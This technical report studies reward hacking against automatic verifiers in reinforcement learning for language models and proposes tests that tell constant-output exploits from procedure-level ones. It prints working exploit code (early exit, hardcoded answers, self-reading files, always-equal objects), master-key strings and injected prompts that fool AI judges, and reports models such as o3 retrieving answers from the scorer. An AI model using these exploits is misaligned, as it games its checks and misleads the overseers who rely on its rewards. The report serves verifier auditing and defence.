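# Output-level versus strategy-level input independence in reward exploits

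## How verifiers reward model outputs, and how exploits get rewarded

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using rewards from an automatic check of each output. Developers apply it mainly to mathematics and programming, where software can compare an answer with a key or run a program against tests. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training language models after pretraining. RLVR builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores outputs with a second model trained to predict human preferences. RLVR keeps the same training objective but replaces the second model with a verification function.

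The check is inexpensive and needs no human annotator, and many researchers thought it was hard to game, but a model can collect the reward without doing the task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of coding models, calls this reward hacking and lists some known forms: modifying or deleting the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status. Code that exits early can be the same few characters on every task, whereas special cases have to change with the tests, and only the procedure for writing them stays the same. An auditor who submits one exit call to every task may therefore see it pass everywhere, but a table of answers copied from one task's tests will fail on nearly all the others.

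### The training loop

The policy is the language model in training. Given a task x as a prompt, it produces an output y. It samples its words at random, so the same x can yield different outputs on different attempts. The verifier V is the program or model that scores the output. In the simplest setting, V(x, y) is 1 if the verifier accepts the output and 0 if it does not.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, sorts verifiers by what they compare an output with. Answer checkers extract the final answer and test whether it equals a reference. Execution-based checkers run the output, usually against unit tests. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge an output, often with access to a reference answer.

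Suppose a set of 200 Python tasks has an execution-based verifier. Each prompt describes a function and shows the assertions that will grade it. The verifier pastes the policy's code above those assertions, runs the file, and reads the exit code, the number a finished process returns to the operating system. By convention, 0 means success. A false assertion raises an error, and Python then exits with code 1. The verifier gives a reward of 1 if the exit code is 0 and a reward of 0 otherwise. An exit code of 0 is evidence that no error stopped the process, but it doesn't show that the assertions ran.

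Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of RLVR into four steps. The policy writes a group of G independent outputs for one task. The verifier gives each a reward. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group, which turns it into an "advantage". Finally it changes the policy's parameters θ:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

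Here η is the step size, A_i is the advantage of output i, and π_θ(y_i | x) is the probability that the policy produces that output for task x. A positive advantage makes the output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

### What one group of outputs teaches

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm that most of the work on verifier errors uses or adapts. Its advantage is simply a standardized reward:

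$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the outputs for the same task. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it never reaches zero. Suppose the policy writes four programs for one of the 200 tasks. Three are genuine attempts that fail, and the fourth ends the process before the assertions run.

| Output | Reward | Advantage |
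|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, wrong formula | 0 | −0.58 |
| Honest attempt, crashes on one input | 0 | −0.58 |
| Honest attempt, syntax error | 0 | −0.58 |
| Code that exits with 0 at once | 1 | +1.73 |

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the exploit's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each honest attempt's is −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the exit call more likely and all three honest attempts less likely, including the one that crashed on a single input and may have been one line away from working. A lone success in a group of G outputs always has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 2.65 in a group of eight. A rare exploit on a task the policy cannot yet solve therefore gets about the largest advantage the formula can give.

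If a correct program replaces one of the failed attempts, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct program and the exploit each get +1. If the exploit had been another failed attempt, the correct program would have gotten +1.73. The formula uses only the rewards, so the difference between the two programs can't affect the result. As Gupta and Joshi point out, GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

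If all four outputs fail or all four pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for this kind of training, points out that such a group contributes no policy gradient. The system therefore drops tasks that produce these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups that contain both passes and failures.

Equal-reward groups matter to an auditor at the start and end of a run. An exploit that the policy never samples cannot raise any reward, so no update can reinforce it directly. Once the policy writes the exploit in all four outputs, the rewards are equal again, and that group gives the policy no signal to return to honest work. The reward curve looks perfect at that point. A filter like the one in *DAPO* would discard the group as solved, because it counts successes with the same verifier that accepted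 the exploit.

### Three wrong programs that pass

A false positive is an output that the verifier rewards even though it does not do the task. A false negative is a correct output that the verifier does not reward. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rewards, P(r = 1 | y is wrong).

The false-positive rate depends on which wrong outputs the verifier is given, as well as on the verifier itself. Suppose the policy writes four outputs for each of the 200 tasks, 600 of the 800 are wrong, and the verifier accepts 30 of the wrong ones. The false-positive rate is 30 / 600, or 5%. If the policy later learns to begin every submission with an exit call, all 800 outputs are wrong, the verifier accepts all of them, and the rate is 100%, even though the verifier hasn't changed. Measuring the rate also requires knowing which outputs are wrong. Egashira, Vero and colleagues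 (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, write V* for the hypothetical verifier that always judges correctly, and note that it is often too expensive or technically infeasible to use in training, so developers use V instead.

One of the 200 tasks calls for a function `sum_even(n)` that adds the even numbers from 1 up to and including n. A correct body is `sum(range(2, n + 1, 2))`. The prompt shows three assertions:

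```python
assert sum_even(1) == 0
assert sum_even(5) == 6
assert sum_even(7) == 12
```

Each of the following programs is wrong, and each one earns the full reward.

```python
# Early exit
import sys
sys.exit(0)
```

```python
# Copied answers
def sum_even(n):
    return {1: 0, 5: 6, 7: 12}[n]
```

```python
# Off-by-one bug
def sum_even(n):
    return sum(range(2, n, 2))
```

The early exit ends the process with code 0 before Python reaches the first assertion, without defining the function. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a similar exploit for pytest, a common Python testing tool, in which the solution function starts with `os._exit(0)` and ends the test process before it has checked anything.

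The copied answers are a case of hardcoding, which means returning the expected test results directly instead of computing them. The assertions do run here, and all of them hold. The program fails on any input outside the table, but the verifier never supplies one. This exploit works only if the policy can see the expected values. In many real environments the tests are hidden, so the policy would first have to find them.

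The program has an off-by-one bug because Python's `range` stops before its upper limit. It leaves out n itself, which is an error only when n is even. For n = 6, it returns 6 instead of 12. All three assertions happen to use odd numbers, so the program passes them, but an assertion for n = 6 would expose the bug.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a training environment of 103 programming problems that was deliberately left open to both the early exit and the copying. A policy could call `sys.exit(0)` before any assertion, or match on the test inputs and return the expected outputs. The test cases were also made incorrect, so a program that solves the stated problem should fail, and one that passes has almost certainly exploited the verifier. This makes false positives easy to count. It also removes most of the honest reward that would compete with the exploits in an ordinary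 run, so honest code earns less reward here than in the 200-task set.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies MBPP, a public collection of short Python tasks whose original test suites have about three assertions each. An extended version has about 105 tests per task, and comparing the two suites shows where the short one may be letting wrong code through. Zhang separates these natural false positives from engineered exploits, which leave a visible artifact in the code, such as an exit call or a table of test inputs. A program with an ordinary bug, such as the off-by-one bug, leaves no such artifact and looks like an honest attempt.

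Whether the bug counts as "reward hacking" is partly a matter of taste. *Coding or Cheating?* defines the term as earning reward without completing the task, which the bug does, but nothing in the program is aimed at the verifier. The distinction makes no difference to the update, because all three programs have a reward of 1 on `sum_even` and would have the same advantage if they were in the same group.

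The exploits give different results on the next task, `count_vowels(s)`, which is tested with the assertions `count_vowels("audio") == 4` and `count_vowels("sky") == 0`. The early exit passes unchanged. The `sum_even` table fails because it does not define the right function, but a policy that repeats the procedure can write `{"audio": 4, "sky": 0}` and pass. The off-by-one bug does not help pass these assertions. A vowel counter that ignores capital letters would also pass, but that is a different bug, missed because of a different gap in the tests.

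### Random and systematic verifier errors

Research on imperfect verifiers already has a standard way to divide errors, which differs from the distinction in this report. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if it is independent of both the task and the output once the true correctness of the output is fixed. A systematic error is a function of the task and the output. If someone submits the same wrong program ten times to a verifier with random errors and a 10% false-positive rate, the program will pass about once. If the verifier's error is systematic and the program triggers it, the program will pass all ten times.

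Random errors are easy to analyze because two numbers describe them completely. Rad and colleagues use δ_FP for the probability that a wrong output gets a 1 and δ_FN for the probability that a correct output gets a 0. With δ_FP = 0.10 and δ_FN = 0.05, the average reward is 0.10 for wrong outputs and 0.95 for correct ones. The difference, 1 − δ_FN − δ_FP, is called Youden's index, J, and is 0.85 here. As long as J is positive, correct outputs have the higher expected advantage, and in Rad and colleagues' model the noise slows learning without changing where it ends up.

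A systematic false positive does not average out like this. On `sum_even`, the exit program earns 1 on every attempt, the same as a correct program. It earns more on average than honest attempts, because those sometimes fail. If the policy solves a task 30% of the time when it tries, trying earns an average reward of 0.3 and exiting earns 1.

All three wrong programs fall in the same category under this division, because the verifier accepts each of them every time, for a reason that lies in the program and the tests. Zhang notes that when a test suite is weak, the same wrong program passes the same tests on every attempt, so it is rewarded every time on that task. A systematic error will therefore recur when the same output is submitted for the same task, but calling it systematic doesn't establish whether the output, or only the procedure behind it, will work on the other 199 tasks.

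Egashira and colleagues group both patterns under one heading in their controlled experiments. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted errors in an otherwise correct verifier. In one version, the verifier accepted any output that contained a chosen word, such as "Certainly". In another, it accepted any number close enough to the right answer. The same word passes for every sum, but the wrong numbers that pass depend on the correct answer. With a tolerance of 10%, the verifier accepts anything between about 71.7 and 87.6 for this sum, whose true value is 79.637. The researchers kept the planted errors simple by design, and they note that real verifiers may have several interacting faults that depend on the input as well as the output.

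Gupta and Joshi adopt the definition but describe a systematic error as one that depends on a property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. That description fits the early exit well but copied answers poorly, because the text `{1: 0, 5: 6, 7: 12}` is acceptable only because it matches one task's assertions. They also add a useful narrower class of exploitable systematic false positives, whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. They place weak MBPP test suites among the errors that a policy cannot exploit, which separates the off-by-one bug from the early exit and the copied answers. Those two can both be exploitable, so they remain in one class.

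Auditors can quickly check a verifier by submitting one worthless output to every task and counting how often it passes. Theorists have made arguments about which rewarded behaviours training can amplify and how fast. Which of the three programs do this check and these arguments cover?

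## How to tell a constant output from a constant procedure

The early exit uses the same text in `sum_even` and `count_vowels`, whereas the copied answers differ between the two tasks and share only the method of writing them. A definition can express this difference through the order of "there is" and "for every". For a constant output, there is one text that works for every task, while for a constant procedure, for every task there is a text that works, and the same method produces it.

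### Definitions

An exploit is output-level if one fixed wrong output earns the reward on every task:

$$\exists y\ \forall x:\quad V(x,y)=1 \ \text{ and }\ V^*(x,y)=0$$

The condition on V*, the ideal verifier, excludes answers that happen to be right. Because "there is an output y" comes before "for every task x", y cannot depend on the task. A program that only calls `sys.exit(0)` meets this definition on all 200 tasks.

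An exploit is strategy-level if one procedure p earns the reward on every task while its output p(x) changes with the task:

$$\exists p\ \forall x:\quad V(x,p(x))=1 \ \text{ and }\ V^*(x,p(x))=0$$

The procedure can use anything the policy can access during the task, such as the prompt and the files in its workspace. For copied answers, the procedure p is roughly "read the assertions, put each input and its expected value in a table, and return the entry for the input".

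An instance-specific false positive passes because of a flaw in one task's check, and no procedure reproduces that success on other tasks. The off-by-one bug in `sum_even` is an example.

The strategy-level formula is too permissive. Suppose each of the 200 tasks has some buggy program that its own assertions miss. A list of those 200 bugs, one per task, would then qualify as p, and any set of weak tests would count as having a strategy-level exploit. To exclude such lists, p must be something a person could state once, without having seen the tasks, and then apply to a new task, such as "Read the assertions and copy the values".

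Some audits define exploits one task at a time. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), an exploit is a patch that passes a task's tests but behaves differently from the reference fix, and a task is "hackable" if it accepts such a patch. This definition is sensible for repairing test suites, but a finding that 200 out of 200 tasks are hackable could mean that the same exit call works on every task, that the same copying method does, or that the tasks have 200 unrelated bugs.

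*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) provides the closest published measure to the output-level definition. It defines a wrong response's universality as the fraction of tasks on which the verifier accepts it. A response with a universality of 1 is "universal", and one that passes on a single task is "idiosyncratic". The exit call scores 200/200, while the copied table for `sum_even` and the off-by-one bug each score 1/200. Universality therefore identifies output-level exploits but doesn't distinguish copied answers from ordinary bugs. The paper's experiments use two-digit answers to multiplication problems, and it notes as a limitation that a shared error there is one identical string and cannot be a shared way of going wrong.

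### The transfer test

A transfer test submits an output that earned its reward on one task to the verifiers of other tasks. Doing this for every pair of tasks gives a matrix:

$$M_{ij} = V(x_j,\ p(x_i))$$

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix is the score that task j's verifier gives to the output written for task i. This report introduces the matrix to keep track of the results, and it is not a standard tool from the literature.

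Two more tasks from the set of 200 are enough for a small example. `last_digit(n)` returns the final digit of a number, and `reverse(s)` returns a string backwards:

```python
assert last_digit(47) == 7
assert last_digit(120) == 0

assert reverse("abc") == "cba"
assert reverse("no") == "on"
```

With the tasks in the order `sum_even`, `count_vowels`, `last_digit`, `reverse`, the matrices for the early exit and the copied answers are:

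$$M^{\text{exit}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad M^{\text{copy}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The 0 in the top row and second column of the copying matrix is the result of submitting the `sum_even` table to `count_vowels`. Renaming the function doesn't help, because the first assertion looks up `"audio"` in `{1: 0, 5: 6, 7: 12}`, which has no such entry, and raises an error.

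For comparison, the off-by-one bug can be turned into a procedure: write an honest solution, but leave out the last item. On `sum_even` this passes, as before. On `count_vowels` it skips the final letter, so "audio" gives 3 instead of 4. On `last_digit` it returns 4 for 47, and on `reverse` it turns "abc" into "ba".

| Procedure | Diagonal rate | Off-diagonal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exit before the assertions | 4/4 | 12/12 |
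| Copy the expected values | 4/4 | 0/12 |
| Leave out the last item | 1/4 | 0/12 |

The off-diagonal rate separates output-level exploits from everything else. The diagonal rate separates a working procedure from a lucky bug, but only if the auditor doesn't select programs because they passed. Suppose the auditor picks from a training log one wrong program that passed for each of the 200 tasks. Every diagonal entry is then 1. If the programs contain 200 unrelated bugs, nearly all the other entries are 0, and the matrix looks just like the one for copied answers. To avoid this, the auditor can write down the suspected procedure, apply it to tasks chosen without looking at the results, and calculate the diagonal rate from those.

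In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) report a case in which successes did not carry over from one prompt to another. They searched for short strings that change an AI judge's verdict on a response from "No" to "Yes". For each string they recorded a "duplication count", the number of prompts on which it does so, which is the sum of one row of the matrix. When they used Omni-Judge to generate the candidates, they found 526 strings that changed its verdict. Of these, 491 contained the reference answer, so the judge was right to accept them. Each of the other 35 worked on only one prompt.

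A correct solution produces the same matrix as copied answers, since a correct `sum_even` passes its own tests and fails those for other tasks. The auditor must therefore also show that the diagonal outputs are wrong. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* does this with a second, stricter evaluator, which calls the submitted function directly and compares the value it returns with the expected one. An early exit fails because it returns no value. A copied table still passes because the stricter evaluator uses the same test inputs. The researchers attribute most of their two Qwen models' passes under this evaluator to hardcoding. To expose the table, the auditor needs an input that the policy hasn't seen, such as `sum_even(6)`.

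A full matrix for 200 tasks takes 40,000 runs. Submitting each output to five other tasks chosen at random takes 1,000, which is enough to tell a rate near 0% from one near 100%.

### An exit call inside a named function

The system prompt in the appendix to Jose and Stastny's paper of September 2026 explains the early exit to the model with an example. The task asks for a function that checks whether one list contains another, and the exploit is:

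```python
def is_sublist(lst, sublst):
    import sys
    sys.exit(0)
```

Python stores `is_sublist` without running it, so the process ends when the first assertion calls the function, before any comparison takes place. This program fails if submitted unchanged to `sum_even`, because the assertion there calls a function it doesn't define, and Python exits with code 1. A word-for-word transfer test would therefore give ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the auditor would put an exit call in the same category as copied answers.

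So the task's names have to be filled in before testing. With `sum_even(n)` in place of `is_sublist(lst, sublst)`, the same body passes, as it does on the other 199 tasks, so the definition of an output-level exploit allows one fixed text with task-specific names filled in.

There has to be a limit on what the auditor may fill in, and a workable rule is to allow only what any submission needs in order to run: the function's name, its arguments, and perhaps a file name. Without a limit, every strategy-level exploit could be described as output-level. For example, the same prompt illustrates hardcoding with a function called `merge_two_lists`, which returns `[1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4]` if its inputs are `[1, 2, 4]` and `[1, 3, 4]`. Someone could call that a fixed text with blanks for the inputs and results. The auditor can check a doubtful case by imagining that the tests' expected values change while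 all the names stay the same. The exit call would still pass unchanged, but the hardcoded function would need new values.

Two other exploits in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* are output-level by this rule. In one, the function returns an object that compares as equal to anything, so every comparison succeeds. This exploit needs only the task's function name. The other, which doesn't need even the name, adds a configuration file that pytest loads automatically and that makes failing tests count as passing.

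### A fixed word inside a varying answer

Egashira and colleagues planted an error that makes the verifier accept any output containing a chosen word. An auditor who looks only for identical outputs may miss a policy that exploits this error. For example, a policy that opens every answer with "Certainly" and then works through a different sum each time may never produce the same text twice.

The transfer test handles this case. The answer to 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 contains "Certainly" and ends in 79.637. If the auditor submits it for a different sum and it still passes, the exploit is output-level, with the word "Certainly" as its fixed part. The test also works with honest answers. Grading 79.637 against its own sum reveals no error because it is correct there, but it is wrong for nearly any other sum, and a verifier that accepts it for one of those has made an error. An auditor can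 therefore run a transfer test before the policy has learned any exploit.

The auditor can find out which part of the answer matters by submitting the word alone and then the answer without the word. In the planted case, the word alone passes on every problem, but the answer without it passes only when the arithmetic is right.

*AdvJudge-Zero* tests its strings on AI judges in two ways, as the entire response and appended to an incorrect solution. Most of the judges accept the strings far less often when they are appended. An auditor therefore has to test a phrase both ways, because testing it on its own does not show what it does inside an answer.

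The policy can also learn something broader than the flaw. Egashira and colleagues found that their models changed their answers in ways that went beyond inserting the trigger word. When the trigger was "python", the models began writing Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and in one example the final answer to the sum above was −33.054. The verifier's error always depends on the same word, but a description of the model's behaviour has to include the code as well.

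### Code that finds the answer when it runs

The verifier for the 200 tasks pastes the policy's code into the same file as the assertions. A program can therefore open its own file and read the answers:

```python
import json

def sum_even(x):
    source = open(__file__).read()
    after = source.split(f"sum_even({json.dumps(x)}) == ")[1]
    return eval(after.splitlines()[0])
```

The program contains no expected values. When the first assertion calls `sum_even(1)`, the program searches the file for `sum_even(1) == ` and returns what follows, which is 0. With only the function name changed, it returns 4 for "audio" and "cba" for "abc", and it fills the four-task matrix with ones. The procedure is constant even though the output varies from call to call.

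*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, lists hardcoding the test answers separately from submitting a solution that reads them from `test_cases.json`, a file in the agent's workspace. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives an example that involves no test file. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The code o3 submitted searched the scoring program's memory through Python's call stack, found the correct answer the scorer had already calculated, and returned it.

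Hardcoded answers require access to the leaked file only while the agent is writing the solution, whereas file-reading code requires access when it runs. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), the hardcoding agent opens `test_cases.json` while it is still working and writes the values it finds into its solution. Locking the file during grading doesn't stop this, because the answers are already in the code, but it does stop a program that reads the file only when it runs. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, the verifiers provide this kind of protection by running the agent's code under a user account that cannot read the expected outputs.

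For the transfer test, the file-reading program is an output-level exploit because the verifier receives the same text each time. An auditor who records only the returned values would group it with the copied answers.

### A phrase that works on two thirds of the tasks

The definitions require an exploit to work on every task, and real exploits often don't. A phrase that an AI judge accepts on two thirds of tasks is plainly more than an instance-specific error, but it doesn't meet the output-level definition. Calling it output-level because it works on "most" tasks hides how often it fails, so the auditor should report its success rate.

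A rate should be reported with the dataset and number of tasks behind it. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, the plain response "Okay," changed the verdict on 87% of wrong answers in one dataset and 50% in another. An equal mixture of the two would give 68.5%, which describes neither dataset. A small sample also makes the rate less certain. If a phrase passes on 13 of 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about 43% to 82%, compared with about 58% to 71% if it passes on 130 of 200.

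The count should also leave out tasks on which the constant output is correct. If "yes" is the right answer to 120 of 200 yes-or-no questions, a perfect verifier accepts a constant "yes" 60% of the time. *Multi-step SWE* includes a similar programming task, calculating the layout of elements on a web page, where a program that always outputs `display: block` gives the correct value for most elements. The constant program doesn't pass because the verifier credits an element only if all of its layout values are right. Under a more generous scoring rule, it would earn partial credit on almost every page even if every individual check were accurate.

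### Where to cut the output

The file-reading program's output is constant if "output" means the submitted text, but varies if it means the value the program returns. Agents that run commands before submitting anything add another possible distinction, between the commands and the submission. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a mixture of agent tasks, reports models that earned rewards by finding existing solutions in their environments. On one bug-fixing task, the model used `git show` to retrieve the fix from the project's version history, then edited the function to match. Much the same procedure would produce a different patch for every bug.

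An auditor who looks only at the text here may find nothing wrong. The patch follows the project's own fix, so it may well be correct, and V* would accept it. The command log shows that the model looked up the answer. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) uses this kind of evidence. It adds the same two opportunities, a hidden solution and readable tests, to 89 tasks and records whether the agent opened them.

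The right cut depends on what the auditor wants to know:

| Purpose | What to compare across tasks | Copied table | File-reading code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a verifier with fixed submissions | Submitted text, names filled in | Varies | Constant |
| Find what to remove from an environment | Files read and commands run, including during grading | Constant | Constant |
| Work out what an update reinforces | All the text that the policy generated | Mostly varies | Mostly constant |
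| Check whether a program does the task | Values returned on new inputs | Varies | Varies |

The entries for training include the word "mostly" because the update applies to the policy's whole output, including any reasoning before the code. A sentence such as "the tests are visible, so I can return their values" might recur almost word for word even when the table that follows it is different.

A procedure identified by the model's actions can still be described narrowly or broadly. The models in *Maco-RL* also copied code from build folders and from a parallel source directory. "Retrieve the fix from Git" and "find any existing copy of the solution" are both procedures, but deleting the version history stops only the first. The developers removed all of these sources.

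The set of tasks matters as much as the cut. The exit call passes on all 200 Python tasks. If the developers add 300 mathematics problems with an answer checker that never runs code, its pass rate drops to 40% (200 of 500), although neither the exploit nor the Python verifier has changed. Similarly, if 50 of the Python tasks hide their assertions, copying the visible values works on at most 150. An audit of one verifier should therefore use the tasks that share it, while an estimate of what a training run will reward needs the run's whole mixture of tasks, in the proportions used for training.

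## Testing a verifier with the same output on every task

An auditor can look for output-level exploits before training by submitting one worthless output to many tasks and counting how often the verifier accepts it. This constant-output probe needs the tasks and the verifier but no policy, and it takes little compute. The main difficulties are choosing the outputs and interpreting a count of zero.

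### Choosing outputs and counting acceptances

Useful outputs for an AI judge include empty text, a lone punctuation mark and a generic opener such as "Solution". A verifier that runs code needs different ones, such as an early exit. For the 200 Python tasks, where every assertion uses `==`, the counts would be:

| Output | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Empty text | 0/200 |
| `Solution` | 0/200 |
| `import sys; sys.exit(0)` | 200/200 |
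| The task's function, returning an object that equals anything | 200/200 |

The empty text fails because the first assertion calls a function that doesn't exist, and "Solution" fails because the name is undefined. An auditor who used a list of phrases meant for AI judges would get only zeros here and miss the exit call.

The auditor should count acceptances separately for each output. The auditor should also submit some correct answers, because a verifier that rejects everything would look perfect if tested only on worthless outputs. Ordinary wrong answers provide a useful baseline. If the verifier accepts 5% of them, a 5% acceptance rate for a full stop is no evidence of a special weakness to full stops.

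### How many tasks to use

Suppose the verifier would accept some output on a fraction p of all tasks, and the auditor tries that output on n tasks chosen at random. The probability that it fails every time is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of seeing at least one acceptance is:

$$P(\text{at least one acceptance}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If a verifier accepts an output on 2% of tasks, an auditor who tries that output on 50 tasks has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of seeing it accepted at least once, and so would miss it more than a third of the time.

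| True acceptance rate | 50 tasks | 150 tasks | 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 2% | 64% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same formula gives a bound when the count is zero. The bound is the value of p at which n failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

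If the verifier accepts the output on none of 200 tasks, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the acceptance rate for that output is below about 1.5%. If it accepts the output on none of 50 tasks, the bound is about 6%.

Whether 1.5% is low enough depends on how often the policy solves tasks honestly. If it solves 30% of them, an output that passes on 1.5% is a poor alternative on average. An output that passes on 30% could be as rewarding as honest work, and testing it on ten tasks would produce at least one acceptance with a probability of 97%. But the overall rate can be low even when the output always works on a small group of tasks, perhaps because they share a faulty test script, so the auditor should also count acceptances separately for each type of task.

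Trying many outputs can also make the best one's pass rate look too high. Suppose 900 strings each have a true pass rate of 30%, and the auditor tries them all on 50 tasks. If the results are independent, the highest-scoring string will probably pass on about half of the tasks. The auditor should therefore test the best strings again on new tasks before reporting a rate for them.

### A constant answer on a chatbot benchmark

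In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges with a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every instruction. Their main target was AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 picks the better of two responses to each of 805 instructions. One response came from the null model and the other from a real language model.

The researchers began with persuasive texts, such as one claiming that the response met every criterion and deserved a high rating, but these won less than 1% of comparisons. They then wrote a text that imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt. It contained a command for the judge to ignore the outputs above it, a new instruction, "Output nothing", and two empty responses to compare. The judge, GPT-4, tended to choose the first of two identical responses, and the researchers had labelled the empty responses so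 that this choice counted as a win for the null model.

This text won 76.8% of comparisons after the benchmark corrected for response length, and 59.5% before. Adding a prefix found by random search raised these win rates to 86.5% and 76.9%. The researchers tuned the prefix on ten instructions from a public dataset, without using the benchmark's own instructions. At the time, the best verified real model had a corrected win rate of 57.5%.

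The result is now mainly of historical interest for RLVR, because this judge had no reference answer to check against. But it shows how much a probe depends on its texts, since an auditor who used only the persuasive ones would have concluded that GPT-4 was a safe judge.

### Ten short texts that pass as answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the probe on judges that do receive a reference answer. They submitted each of ten texts, which they call "master keys", as the entire response to every question. The texts were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

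The questions came from five test sets. GSM8K (1,319 questions), MATH (5,000) and AIME 1983–2024 (933) cover mathematics from primary school to competition level. Multi-subject RLVR (6,000) and a sample of NaturalReasoning (5,000) cover other subjects. The judges included general-purpose models and three models trained specifically to check answers: Multi-sub RM, General-Verifier and Omni-Judge.

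| Judge | Average rate | Highest rate | Text and dataset with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K; "Solution", AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
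| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | Blank space, NaturalReasoning |

These models are all from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are no guide to newer judges. A policy needs only one text that works, so a verifier's highest rate matters more than its average. General-Verifier has one of the lower averages, but it accepts "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME questions. It accepts "Solution" on 0.1% of them and a full stop on none.

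The choice of questions matters just as much. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 0.0% of the 6,000 Multi-subject RLVR questions and on 57.7% of the MATH questions. If it had accepted none of the 6,000, the 3/n rule would put its rate on Multi-subject RLVR below 0.05%, but that bound would not apply to MATH.

Small changes in wording also have a large effect on how often a verifier accepts a text. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Solution:" 36.6% of the time and "The solution" only 7.6%, so a probe should include several variants of each phrase. To find new texts, Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short sentences and words for ones similar to their originals.

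Zhao and colleagues suggest that large models accept a colon as a correct response, even with the correct answer in the prompt, because they tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own answer, ignoring the response. As a partial check, they removed the question from the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, where the judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

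Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not reliably help. On GSM8K, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average false positive rate from 12.8% to 87.6%. The auditor therefore has to run the probe with the same prompt and sampling settings that training will use.

Measuring a verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor substitute for testing it with the same output on every task. Qwen2.5-72B judged 94.3% of cases correctly on VerifyBench, a benchmark for judges with reference answers, but accepted the ten texts two thirds of the time. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* that empty characters and garbled text fooled most of the AI verifiers they tested. Fine-tuning made the verifiers more accurate on ordinary answers, but in some cases also made them easier to fool.

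### Searching for strings automatically

Li and colleagues replaced the hand-picked list with a search. Their method, AdvJudge-Zero, uses the judge model itself to suggest strings:

1. Take 50 questions from a dataset. Give the model each question, followed by a heading for the solution, and leave the solution blank.
2. Find the model's 300 likeliest first tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Extend them by one token and keep the 200 likeliest results. Continue with 100, 50, 25 and 10 strings, and finish with 5 strings of seven tokens. This is called a beam search, and it gives 690 candidates per question.
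3. Put each candidate into the full judging prompt as the whole response, next to the reference answer. Compare the model's scores for "No" and "Yes" as its next word.
4. Rank the strings that produce a "Yes" by the number of questions on which they do so.

The comparison in step 3 is a subtraction:

$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}}$$

Here z is the score (logit) the model gives each word. If F is negative, the judge accepts the response. When two strings work on the same number of questions, the one with the more negative average F ranks higher.

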